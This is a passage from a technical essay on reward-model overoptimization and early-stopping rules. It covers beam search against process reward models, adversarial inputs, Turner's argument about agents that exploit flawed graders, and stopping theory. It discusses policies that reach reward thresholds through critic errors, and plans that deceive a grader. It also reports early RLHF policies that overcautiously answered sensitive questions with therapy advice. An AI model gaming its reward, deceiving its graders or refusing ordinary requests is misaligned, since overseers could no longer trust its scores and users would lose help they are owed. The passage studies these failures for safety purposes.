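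*Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021), an earlier study of a simpler kind of Boltzmann machine, attributes this peak in quality entirely to training runs too short to reach equilibrium. When the runs are long enough, there is no peak, and extra sampling does no harm.

More recent image models don't always perform best when sampled for the number of steps used in training. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, trained a 609-million-parameter energy function on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 40 steps per run. They then sampled for 40, 60 or 80 steps. In the table, precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

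| Sampling steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (as in training) | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

At 40 steps the images still contained some noise. The FID halved between 40 and 60 steps, then got slightly worse by 80. Individual images became steadily more recognizable up to at least 120 steps, while the collection became less varied. Larger steps had the same effect as more steps.

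The best run length therefore depends on what the developer wants. Someone who needs one clear picture of a lemon should run the sampler for longer than someone who needs a varied set of lemons. An average score at the data's level does not determine the best length. If training held the 40-step samples at that level, stopping there would have given an FID of 7.63 when 3.82 was available.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover this model. Lee and colleagues started about 99 percent of their training runs from samples saved from earlier runs, and they added other terms to the training objective, one of which directly rewards low energy in the samples.

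*Distance Marching for Generative Modeling* (2026) reports that another model, Energy Matching, works best with 325 steps, although each step covers a hundredth of the nominal path, so 100 should be enough. Energy Matching's training combines the usual contrast between data and samples with a different objective, so there is less reason to expect a peak at any particular training length.

### Training that keeps long runs realistic

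Developers can also repair the energy function so that sampling doesn't have to stop early. Nijkamp and colleagues call this convergent learning. The samples in each training step must approximately follow p, so that training can find the unrealistic images to which p assigns high probability and lower that probability.

Sampling took about 20,000 steps per update when every run started from noise. The team shortened this by keeping a store of 10,000 images. For each update, they took 100 images from the store, continued sampling from them for 500 steps and put the results back. Because the parameters changed slowly, an image that had been through many updates was close to the result of one very long run.

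The amount of noise also had to be right. With too little, sampling just moves to lower energy, and training fits the gradient to the length of the run. With enough noise, training must instead balance the gradient against the noise, which does not depend on the run's length. For small images with pixel values between −1 and 1, a step size ε of about 0.015 worked. The resulting models were, to the team's knowledge, the first of their kind whose long-run samples looked realistic.

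*A Neural Network MCMC sampler that maximizes Proposal Entropy* (2020) reduced the computation further by training a second network to propose better moves. The method needed 40 sampling steps per update, compared with 500 for an earlier model, and its samples remained stable over a run of 100,000 steps.

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) trained separate models for short, medium and long runs. The short-run model made its best images after about 250 steps. The medium-run model, meant to clean up images altered to fool a classifier, kept images intact for about 2,000 steps. Both gave defective images when run well beyond the lengths they were tuned for.

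For the long-run model, the team kept new images in a separate store until they had been through at least 50,000 steps, and only then used them to update the parameters. Very long runs still tended to oversaturate, so the team added a fixed, previously trained energy function and a penalty on extreme pixel values. The results were fairly stable:

| Dataset | FID after 100,000 steps | FID after 1 million steps |
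|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| Celeb-A (faces) | 37.4 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 82.3 | 77.8 |

These runs started from images made by a separate, pretrained generator. They show that the energy function leaves decent images mostly intact, but they don't show that it can create such images from noise.

The short-run models made better images, with an FID of 22.1 on CIFAR-10 and 19.7 on Celeb-A. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, since Hill and colleagues used 5,000 samples for the long runs and 50,000 for the short ones, and FID tends to be higher with fewer samples. They still conclude that good images are easier to get from short runs on a defective energy function than from long runs on a sound one. Stopping early is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants good images. Convergent learning is worthwhile when the developer needs to trust the scores, because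 a short-run model's scores are not trustworthy. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) concentrates on stored, continuing runs because the distribution p of a model trained with short, restarted runs does not match the data.

The nearest equivalent for reward models is to retrain the critic on the outputs of the optimized policy. In the iterated retraining simulations described earlier, this reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Those simulations retrained the critic only a few times, while energy-based training updates its critic against fresh samples at every step, often hundreds of thousands of times.

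### What is missing with a frozen reward model

Developers normally freeze a reward model before optimizing a policy against it, so the reward model does not adapt to the optimizer. The policy can then reach the reference score with bad outputs, as in the earlier four-output example.

Suppose a reward model adds up two features of an answer, clarity and confidence of tone. The human demonstrations average 1 on each, for a score of 2. Optimization produces a policy that averages 0.2 on clarity and 1.8 on confidence. Its score is also 2, so the halting rule accepts it.

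Energy-based training would keep updating the critic at this point, whereas a frozen critic's weights stay fixed. The demonstrations have more clarity and less confidence than the policy's answers, so the next update would raise the weight on clarity and lower the weight on confidence. The policy's answers would then score worse than the demonstrations, and training would continue until they matched the demonstrations in average clarity and average confidence.

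A real reward model has many more features. One built on a typical language model with 7 billion parameters has about 4,000, which its last layer turns into one score. The halting rule controls only one weighted sum of the features' averages, so the optimizer can reach the required sum through any mixture of features that are easy to change.

A limit on individual scores leaves the same gap.

Copying the energy-based method in full would train the policy to imitate the demonstrations, because the critic would continuously learn to score them above the policy's current outputs. At convergence, the policy would get no extra reward for improving on the demonstrations. People often preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' models to the human references, a result the models could not have achieved under such a critic. Developers use reward models partly to go beyond their demonstrations,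 so they have a reason to give up the protection that comes with imitation.

The closest thing to a test of the frozen case uses images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network makes images while a critic learns to tell them from real ones. In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic gives each image an unrestricted score. Nijkamp and colleagues took such a critic, trained on photographs of flowers, and ran long Langevin sampling on its score. The critic had been trained against a generator trained to raise its score, but not against a Langevin sampler. The long runs ended in unrealistic images.

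This shows that a critic can be good enough to train one optimizer and still fail under another, but it is weak evidence about stopping at a reference score. The team included the critic only for comparison and showed only the ends of long runs, so the images may or may not have looked better when their scores first matched those of real flowers. Energy-based models trained against Langevin sampling have also failed in long runs, so the change of optimizer may not be the only cause.

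A developer who uses the halting rule on a reward model can check for this problem with little computation by running the policy's outputs at the stopping point and the demonstrations through the reward model, then comparing their average last-layer features as well as their scores. A large difference in the features means that the policy has reached the reference score with outputs that differ from the demonstrations. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, since the reward model may have no feature for whatever has gone wrong.

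## Search and gradient ascent against a fixed critic

Best-of-n applies the critic once, to finished outputs from the base policy. Search methods apply it to unfinished outputs and use the scores to decide what to generate next. Gradient ascent uses the critic's gradient to change the output directly. Search and gradient ascent can both reach outputs that the base policy would almost never produce, so a score typical of trusted examples is weaker evidence of quality with these methods than with best-of-n.

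### Using the critic along the way

Beam search builds several outputs side by side. On a mathematics problem it works like this:

1. The base policy writes several possible first steps.

2. The critic scores each one.

3. The search keeps the w highest-scoring steps, where w is the beam width, and discards the rest.

4. The base policy writes several continuations of each survivor, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished.

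*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares value models and process reward models as critics to guide search. The value models estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and the process reward models estimate whether each step is correct.

Tree search can also return to branches it left earlier. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search completes trial solutions from a branch, scores them and uses the average to decide where to search next. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes an intermediate method, lookahead search, which generates up to k further steps before scoring the current one. Beam search is the case k = 0.

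Gradient ascent starts from some input x, such as an image or a numerical encoding of a molecule, and repeats

new x = x + η × (gradient of the score at x)

where η is the step size. This is Langevin sampling without the noise.

As with quantilizers, the effects of selecting at every step multiply. Picking the best of 4 candidates at each of 20 steps can make a complete solution up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely as under the base policy, while picking the best of 4 complete solutions can make it at most 4 times as likely. Plain gradient ascent has no base policy, so no such bound applies to it.

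### How errors compound

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) calls an unfinished solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. A beam search that loses its last viable solution cannot recover. If each round of pruning keeps a viable solution 95 percent of the time, the search still has one after 20 rounds only 36 percent of the time.

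A larger beam width w helps because the search fails only if w bad candidates outscore every viable one. Generating more candidates per step has the same mixed effects as increasing n in best-of-n, and if the base policy is weak, most of the extra candidates are bad.

The search first discards candidates based on their early scores, which are the least reliable. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* that a process reward model's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

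Beam search can fail even when the critic makes no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems with H steps in which the critic is an exact value function, yet beam search misses the best answer at any width up to 2^(H/2 − 1). For a 40-step problem, that width is about 524,000. This can happen when a value function averages over the base policy's continuations. A first step that leads to one excellent answer and many poor ones then has a low average, so the search discards it.

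### Where a limit could act

A developer could limit each step by scoring the steps of trusted solutions with the same critic, then excluding any candidate step that scores higher or clipping its score. The threshold would have to depend on the step's position in the solution. With a value model, a sound first step on a hard problem may deserve a score of 0.3, so a threshold of 0.9 taken from finished solutions would have no effect until late in the search. With a process reward model, steps in correct solutions often score close to the maximum of 1, so the threshold would affect only a narrow range of scores.

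A limit on the finished output is simpler, but it can't recover viable solutions that the search has already discarded. The halting rule also needs to change, because an incomplete proof is useless. When the score reaches the reference level, the search could stop selecting and let the base policy write the rest.

The remaining option is to limit the search budget. Cinquin and colleagues tested an adaptive limit that decides when to stop drawing candidates for each step, much like Kalayci and colleagues' cost-based rule for best-of-n. Its average accuracy was 70.5 or 71.4 percent, depending on the cost setting, compared with 72.7 percent for best-of-8. Like the best-of-n rule, it saves computation but does not guard against the critic's errors.

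### Adversarial inputs with ordinary scores

An adversarial input exploits a critic's errors, whether an optimizer found it or an attacker made it, and it need not have an extreme score. If gradient ascent starts below the reference score and takes small steps, it has to cross that score before exceeding it. In a 500-dimensional space, the inputs with any given score usually form a 499-dimensional surface. The reference examples are a few points on that surface, and the ascent can cross it far from them.

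*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows how a nearly perfect critic can still have errors for a search to find. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points. But its boundary between the two classes was an ellipsoid that lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one along most of its axes. The network therefore misclassified some points on each sphere, although none of the 10 million random points were among them.

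A simplified version shows how this affects a stopping rule. Suppose that in 500 dimensions, good inputs lie at distance 1.3 from the centre and bad inputs at distance 1. The critic sums the squared coordinates, weighting ten of them by 1.5 and the other 490 by 0.75. Gradient ascent starts from a bad input and keeps its distance at 1, so the input stays bad.

| Input | Distance from centre | Share of squared length in the ten coordinates | Score |
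|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bad input | 1 | 2% | 0.77 |
| Typical good input | 1.3 | 2% | 1.29 |
| Bad input, ascent halted at the reference score | 1 | 72% | 1.29 |
| Bad input, ascent continued to the end | 1 | 100% | 1.50 |

This critic makes almost no errors on random inputs. A random bad input would have to be about 35 standard deviations above average to score even 1.0. The exclusion rule rejects the input in the last row but accepts the one in the third row, which has exactly the score of a typical good input.

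Comparing features as well as scores, as the previous section suggested, would catch this case, because 72 percent is far from 2 percent. But an optimizer can also match features. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) made barely visible changes to photographs that caused a network's internal features for each one to closely resemble those of an unrelated picture. Those attacks targeted the features directly, whereas an optimizer that only raises the score is not specifically pushed to match them.

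People disagree about how common such inputs are. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about AI risk, one character expects any function learned from messy data to have inputs that look typical to the AI but not to people. The other replies that adversarial examples often reflect features that help prediction, which makes it more plausible that further training could remove them.

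### Wide beams in machine translation

Machine translation has a long record of search against a fixed critic, the translation model's own probability for a sentence. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam for several language pairs and found that translation quality rose and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

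*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) compared beam search with exact search, which always finds the model's most probable translation, on English–German news. It measured quality with BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human translation. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3 and missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of sentences. Exact search scored 2.1, and its output was empty for 51.8 percent of sentences.

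The most probable output can be strange even when the probabilities are right. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any single sequence with 60 heads, but so many sequences have about 60 heads that flipping the coin 100 times nearly always produces one of them.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a sampler that favors words whose probability is close to the expected level, instead of the most probable words. A word's surprise is −log₂ of its probability, and the entropy is the average surprise at that point in the text. The sampler adds words to a pool, starting with those whose surprise is closest to the entropy, until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. It then picks from the pool in proportion to probability.

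Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy is 1.75 bits. The second word's surprise is closest to the entropy. If the chosen level is 0.2, the sampler keeps only that word and discards the most probable one.

Meister and colleagues tested the method on story writing and summarization. Human raters found its quality competitive with that of other samplers, and it consistently reduced repetition. This is some evidence for a two-sided rule like the target rule, applied at every step. However, the target comes from the model's own distribution, not from trusted examples, and the sampler still draws words at random from that distribution. Without random sampling, a typical score guarantees much less. For example, 60 heads followed by 40 tails has exactly the typical probability for the biased coin,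 but it clearly doesn't look like ordinary flips.

### Search against process reward models

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* reports a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. At small budgets, beam search beat best-of-n, but at large budgets it often fell behind, especially on easy problems. Some high-scoring solutions repeated uninformative steps at the end.

Yu, Li and Wang measured how often 7-billion-parameter models produced at least one correct finished solution. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model beat plain repeated sampling by over 20 percentage points when each produced one solution. With 32 solutions each, search did worse by about 5 points on GSM8K and by nearly 30 on the harder MATH set. The researchers also traced failed searches guided by a value model and attributed 77 to 89 percent of them to the critic discarding every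 viable candidate. Their measure shows how often search discards right answers, but it favors repeated sampling, which would still need a way to pick the right answer out of 32.

Cinquin and colleagues did include that final choice. Across 23 sets of problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model and its matching process reward model, best-of-8 averaged 72.7 percent correct, beam search up to 71.9 percent and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2 percent. These differences were not statistically significant, though the searches generated much more text. Greedy best-first search, which relies most heavily on intermediate scores, reached only 46.0 percent. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct in 79.8 percent of cases, so a better critic could have raised the best-of-8 score by about 7 points without any search.

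The problem persists in newer reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply for R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than 2, and that it levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

The critic's accuracy makes a large difference. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search with two critics on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One critic was the model's own confidence in its text, and the other was a trained process reward model. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed between no selection and a beam width of 4.

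| Model | Own confidence | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

Here Δ is the gap in true quality between the one correct candidate and the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. Beyond this n, the highest-scoring wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. With Δ = 2σ, this limit is about 8 candidates.

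This is too pessimistic as a stopping rule. With 16 candidates and Δ = 2σ, the top-scoring candidate is correct 59 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. Random noise alone cannot make selection worse than no selection, for the same reason as in best-of-n. The losses for Llama and Mistral therefore suggest that their confidence scores systematically favoured wrong steps, perhaps because those steps were fluent.

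Joo and Klabjan leave the scores alone and make the beam more varied, because a critic that overrates one solution probably overrates similar ones too. From the total score of the solutions it keeps, their method subtracts

B × √(sum of the similarities between all pairs)

where each solution also counts as a pair with itself, and B reflects how large the critic's errors may be. Take B = 0.5 and room for two solutions. Two near-copies that each score 0.90 get 1.80 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.80. Two unrelated solutions scoring 0.90 and 0.70 get 1.60 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89, so the search keeps the unrelated pair.

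On MATH-500 with 64 parallel solutions, the new method raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini from 66.4 to 70.2 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for best-of-n. It raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 76.6 to 78.8 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for best-of-n. The average relative gains over ordinary beam search were 17 to 35 percent, but they depend heavily on two competition sets with only 30 problems each. With noise of standard deviation 1 added to the scores, ordinary beam search lost 12.7 percent of its accuracy and the new method lost 1.4 percent.

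None of these teams used the step scores of trusted solutions to set a limit. Such a limit might remove some steps that the critic overrates, but it could not restore a viable step that the critic underrates, and underrating a viable step is just as fatal to a search.

### Designing molecules and proteins

In offline design, researchers train a critic on a fixed set of measured designs to predict the measurements, then optimize new designs against it. They run laboratory tests only at the end, so they can't see when true quality peaks during optimization.

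In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues looked for overoptimization by training separate control critics on the same biological targets. As optimization raised the first critic's score, the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. In *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto traced this to poorly built critics that disagreed before optimization began. With better critics, the optimized molecules scored well on both the optimized critic and the controls.

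Another remedy is to train the critic against the optimizer. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) do this in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. During training, they run a fixed number of gradient ascent steps from known designs and add a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

α × (average score of the ascended designs − average score of the known designs)

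The method lowers the critic's scores on the designs that gradient ascent reaches during training, then uses the same number of ascent steps, 50, to produce the final designs. It resembles short-run energy-based training, except that the critic must also predict the measurements, so better designs can still score higher.

The same group's *Design-Bench* (2022) compares such methods on tasks where the researchers hide the best designs from the optimizer. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the table gives the true quality of the best one, on a scale where the best design in the full dataset scores 1.

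| Task | Best visible design | Gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence that binds a protein | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Body of a simulated four-legged robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.94 |

On the robot task, ordinary gradient ascent did worse than the best design it was given, and the conservative critic fixed this. The conservative critic did not improve results on the DNA and protein tasks. On the DNA task, a rule that kept true quality at the level of the best visible design would have given up more than half of the available quality. Reporting only the best of 128 designs hides how many of the others failed, which matters if a laboratory can test only a few.

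### Turner's argument about searching over plans

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should not build agents that search for whatever plan a grader (a critic of plans) rates highest. The grader may overrate some plans, and the more plans an agent compares, the more strongly it selects for overrated ones. If the agent can consider nearly every possible plan, the highest-rated plan will probably be one that exploits a flaw in the grader.

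Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard. If the son cares about working hard, he keeps doing so as he gets smarter. If he cares only about plans that his mother would rate as hard-working, he eventually looks for flaws in her judgment. Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent at the agent's own level of ability. His argument covers only agents that seek high ratings when they plan, not every use of a grader to give rewards in training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes the milder claim that a helper model is more likely to be exploited if it supplies the signal that the main system is optimized for, and this claim does cover training.

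Replies to Turner raised several objections:

- Planning may be too useful to give up. An AI that maximizes might outcompete one that does not, so developers would still need a safe way to search. Turner answered that full maximization wastes effort, because the agent must defend its own judgment against the plans it generates.
- An agent that considers only a few plans still picks the best of them, and people who reason this way sometimes join cults. Turner accepted that people can fall for bad ideas, but he expects sensible agents to avoid looking for them.
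- Giving an agent the right values directly has a similar flaw. An AI that values diamonds might search for cheaper ways to make them and settle on something that its concept of a diamond wrongly includes.

The last objection seems the strongest because it moves the problem from the grader to the agent's learned concepts, which may be no more reliable.

Turner also considered agents that do not maximize, but objected that a random plan above a high threshold might still be disastrous. He added that if ratings had a maximum, many bad plans would probably reach it. Stopping at a typical score is open to the same objection. It removes the son's reason to seek an absurdly high rating, but he may still deceive his mother if that is the easiest way to get an ordinary one.

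Whether the objection succeeds depends on where the plans come from. Suppose a million good plans and a trillion plans that deceive the grader have typical ratings. An agent that picks uniformly among them will almost always pick a deceptive one. Now suppose the agent draws from a model of what people propose. One in a million of these plans is deceptive, and a tenth of them have typical ratings. The bound for selection from a fixed policy then limits the chance that the chosen plan is deceptive to 1 in 100,000. Most of the safety comes from the trusted source of plans, and the limit on the score only keeps selection from undoing it. The agent also gives up plans that people would never propose, which makes the objection about competition harder to dismiss.

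## What early-stopping theory requires

The halting rule resembles early stopping, a technique that statisticians have used since the 1970s to fit noisy data. They can prove when it works and how well, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the noise and the optimizer's path, and not all of these hold for a policy trained against a critic.

### Why stopping early reduces noise

Suppose we want to predict a number from several inputs by least squares, which means choosing the weights with the smallest average squared error on n examples. Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero and takes repeated steps of size η towards a better fit. The weights can be split into independent directions, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the least-squares solution by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps gradient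 descent has covered the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

With η = 0.1 and t = 20, this is 88 percent for λ = 1 and only 2 percent for λ = 0.01.

The direction with the smaller λ is slower to fit, and its weight is also harder to estimate, because inputs that barely vary along a direction provide little information about its effect. If the noise in each example has variance σ², the least-squares weight in a direction has an error variance of σ²/(nλ).

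With σ² = 1, n = 100 and true weights of 1 in the first direction and 0.3 in the second, the expected squared error of the weights is as follows.

| Steps | Error from signal not yet fitted | Error from fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.101 | 0.008 | 0.109 |
| 86 | 0.076 | 0.017 | 0.093 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.410 | 0.422 |
| No stopping | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Stopping at 86 steps gives the lowest error, less than a tenth of the full solution's. Stopping anywhere between 20 and 200 steps gives an error within 20% of that minimum.

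### Ridge regression and the statistical guarantees

Ridge regression instead limits the weights with a penalty, adding α times their squared size to the average squared error. It fits the fraction λ/(λ + α) in each direction. With α = 1/(ηt), which is 0.5 after 20 steps, that fraction is 67 percent for λ = 1 and 2 percent for λ = 0.01, roughly the same pattern as early stopping.

The two methods are closely related. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that each step of gradient descent gives the exact solution to a penalized problem, with a different penalty in each direction. After 20 steps in the example, the penalties are 0.14 for λ = 1 and 0.49 for λ = 0.01. They also prove that, for very small steps, the expected error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the matching α. Gao and colleagues'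 finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping is similar, but it is empirical and less precise.

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, work out how the stopping time should depend on the amount of data. They compare the path that gradient descent takes on m examples with the path it would take on unlimited data. With a constant step size, the gap between the paths grows at most in proportion to t/√m. The unlimited-data path approaches the truth at a rate of t^(−r), where r measures how smooth the true function is. Balancing the two gives

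t ≈ m^(1/(2r + 2)), with an error of order m^(−r/(2r + 2))

For r = 1, sixteen times as much data doubles the stopping time and halves the error bound. But in practice, nobody knows r.

*Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) gives a stopping rule that can be computed from the data. At each step, the rule compares a bound on the signal not yet fitted with a bound on the noise already fitted, and it stops training when the noise bound becomes the larger of the two. Until then, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηt). At the stopping point, this guarantee is within a constant factor of the best that any method could achieve for several standard families of functions. If training continues, a lower bound on the expected error rises.

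In simulations with more than 50 examples, this rule did better than the hold-out method, which trains on half the data and stops when the error on the other half begins to rise. But the rule assumes that the true function belongs to a known family, and Raskutti and colleagues point out that the hold-out method might work better when that assumption is wrong.

### Stopping at the noise level

Morozov's discrepancy principle is the classical rule closest to stopping at a reference score. The residual is the gap between the data and the current fit, and the rule stops the fitting when the squared residual falls to the level that noise alone would produce.

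Suppose there are 100 measurements, each with noise of variance 1. Because of the noise, even the true signal leaves a total squared residual of about 100, give or take 14. If the current fit leaves 300, it is still missing some of the signal. If it leaves 40, it is closer to the data than the true signal is, so it must have fitted some of the noise. The rule therefore stops when the residual falls to 100.

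Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2016) prove in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems* that a rule of this kind comes close to the best possible stopping time under suitable conditions. The threshold should be the number of measurements times the noise variance, and an error in the threshold of about the size of the random fluctuation does little harm. The rule works poorly when the ideal stop comes very early. In the example, a weak signal that adds only 5 to the residual would be indistinguishable from chance variations of 14.

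The halting rule works similarly. Trusted examples show what good outputs score, just as the noise level shows how large a residual the true solution leaves, and going past either is a warning sign. The analogy fails in two ways.

First, the truth is the best possible fit, while the trusted examples are only good. A residual well below the noise level shows that the fit has absorbed noise, but a score above the reference level may just mean that the output is better than the examples. Human raters often judged Stiennon and colleagues' summaries better than the reference summaries, for instance.

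Second, a residual at the right level does not guarantee a good fit. A bad fit could leave 50 worth of signal in the residual and absorb 50 worth of noise, giving the same residual of 100 as a good fit. Gradient descent avoids such fits because of the order in which it learns, not because of the threshold. Similarly, a policy can reach the reference score through the critic's errors, and the halting rule allows this.

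### Which assumptions hold for a policy

The discrepancy principle depends on three assumptions:

1. The noise level is known in advance or can be estimated from the data.
2. The optimizer's path fits most of the signal before most of the noise.
3. Optimization begins from a fixed starting point, usually zero.

The noise level is the hardest to replace. In regression, the noise is already in the data when fitting begins, and further steps cannot make the measurements worse. But a policy keeps producing new outputs, and the critic's errors on them can be larger than any it made before. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes critics that predicted human choices well over the ordinary range of scores but less accurately when both answers in a comparison scored highly, partly because good answers are harder to tell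 apart. The scores of human demonstrations don't provide an estimate of this error, since a demonstration that scores 2 might deserve 2 or 1.

The second assumption holds only sometimes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, average quality rose before it fell, but with some of Khalaf and colleagues' critics it fell from the first extra sample. In least squares, λ sets both how fast a direction is learned and how noisy it is, so the reliable directions are always learned first. A policy has no such link between learning speed and reliability. It learns whatever outputs are easy to produce and well rewarded, which can include outputs the critic wrongly scores highly.

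The Anthropic team ran into this when training a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. Many of their early policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated responses, such as advice to seek therapy. Refusing is easier to learn than helping. The team compared a policy's scores with the spread of scores in the critic's comparison data. Its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range, so they concluded that it was overoptimized on one and probably underoptimized on the other. A single threshold on the average score could easily have missed this, because the low scores would offset the high ones. (The comparison data consisted of model-written answers, so this was not a test of trusted examples.)

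The fixed start is the easiest assumption to satisfy, because training begins from a known base policy. It also seems to matter. When developers repeatedly retrain the critic, they can continue from the latest policy or return to the base policy each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that returning to the base policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimization. But a base policy is less neutral than a weight of zero, because it may already often produce something the critic overrates, as with Wahi's critic B.

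### A stopping rule based on the angle between rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for reinforcement learning that needs a limit on how far the proxy reward can differ from the true one. The rule doesn't need a noise level or trusted examples.

They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. For each policy, they count how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, and we can treat it as a point in space. The policy's expected total reward is

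Σ (how often the policy takes action a in state s) × (reward for a in s)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, like a cut gemstone.

Training on the proxy moves the policy through this solid in four stages.

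1. From a starting point inside the solid, the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too.

2. The policy reaches a face and cannot go any further in that direction.

3. It turns and slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest.

4. The new direction may point away from the true reward, in which case the true reward starts to fall. Every further face forces another turn, with the same risk.

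Suppose the developer is confident that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward can fall once that sum exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

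where the vector's length is measured after removing any part that is the same for all policies.

For example, let θ = 30° and the vector's length be 1. The policy hits a face and turns 70° away from the proxy. Each unit of distance still adds cos 70° = 0.34 to the proxy reward, but this is less than sin 30° = 0.5, so the rule stops. The policy's angle to the true reward could be anywhere from 40° to 100°, so continuing could raise the true reward by up to 0.77 per unit of distance or lower it by up to 0.17.

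Karwowski and colleagues prove that if θ is at least as large as the real angle, the true reward never falls before training stops. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also shrinks as training goes on, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. If θ is too small, the rule may do no better than unlimited optimization.

Tests of the rule covered 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and randomly generated environments. Without stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up a lot of true reward by stopping too soon.

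| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping |
|---|---|
| Random | 10% |
| Tree | 20–21% |
| Grid | 29–31% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% |
| Cliff | 44% |

The ranges cover two ways of varying the strength of optimization. Most of the loss comes from stopping as a precaution, since in about four-fifths of cases the true reward would not have fallen without it. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward.

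This rule responds to how fast the proxy reward rises, not to its level, so a reference score would stop the policy at the right place only by coincidence. In the 30° example, suppose the policy gains 1 unit of proxy reward before it reaches the face. A reference score of 0.5 would stop it halfway there, when further progress was still safe, while a score of 1.2 would let it slide about 0.6 units along the face, where the true reward may be falling.

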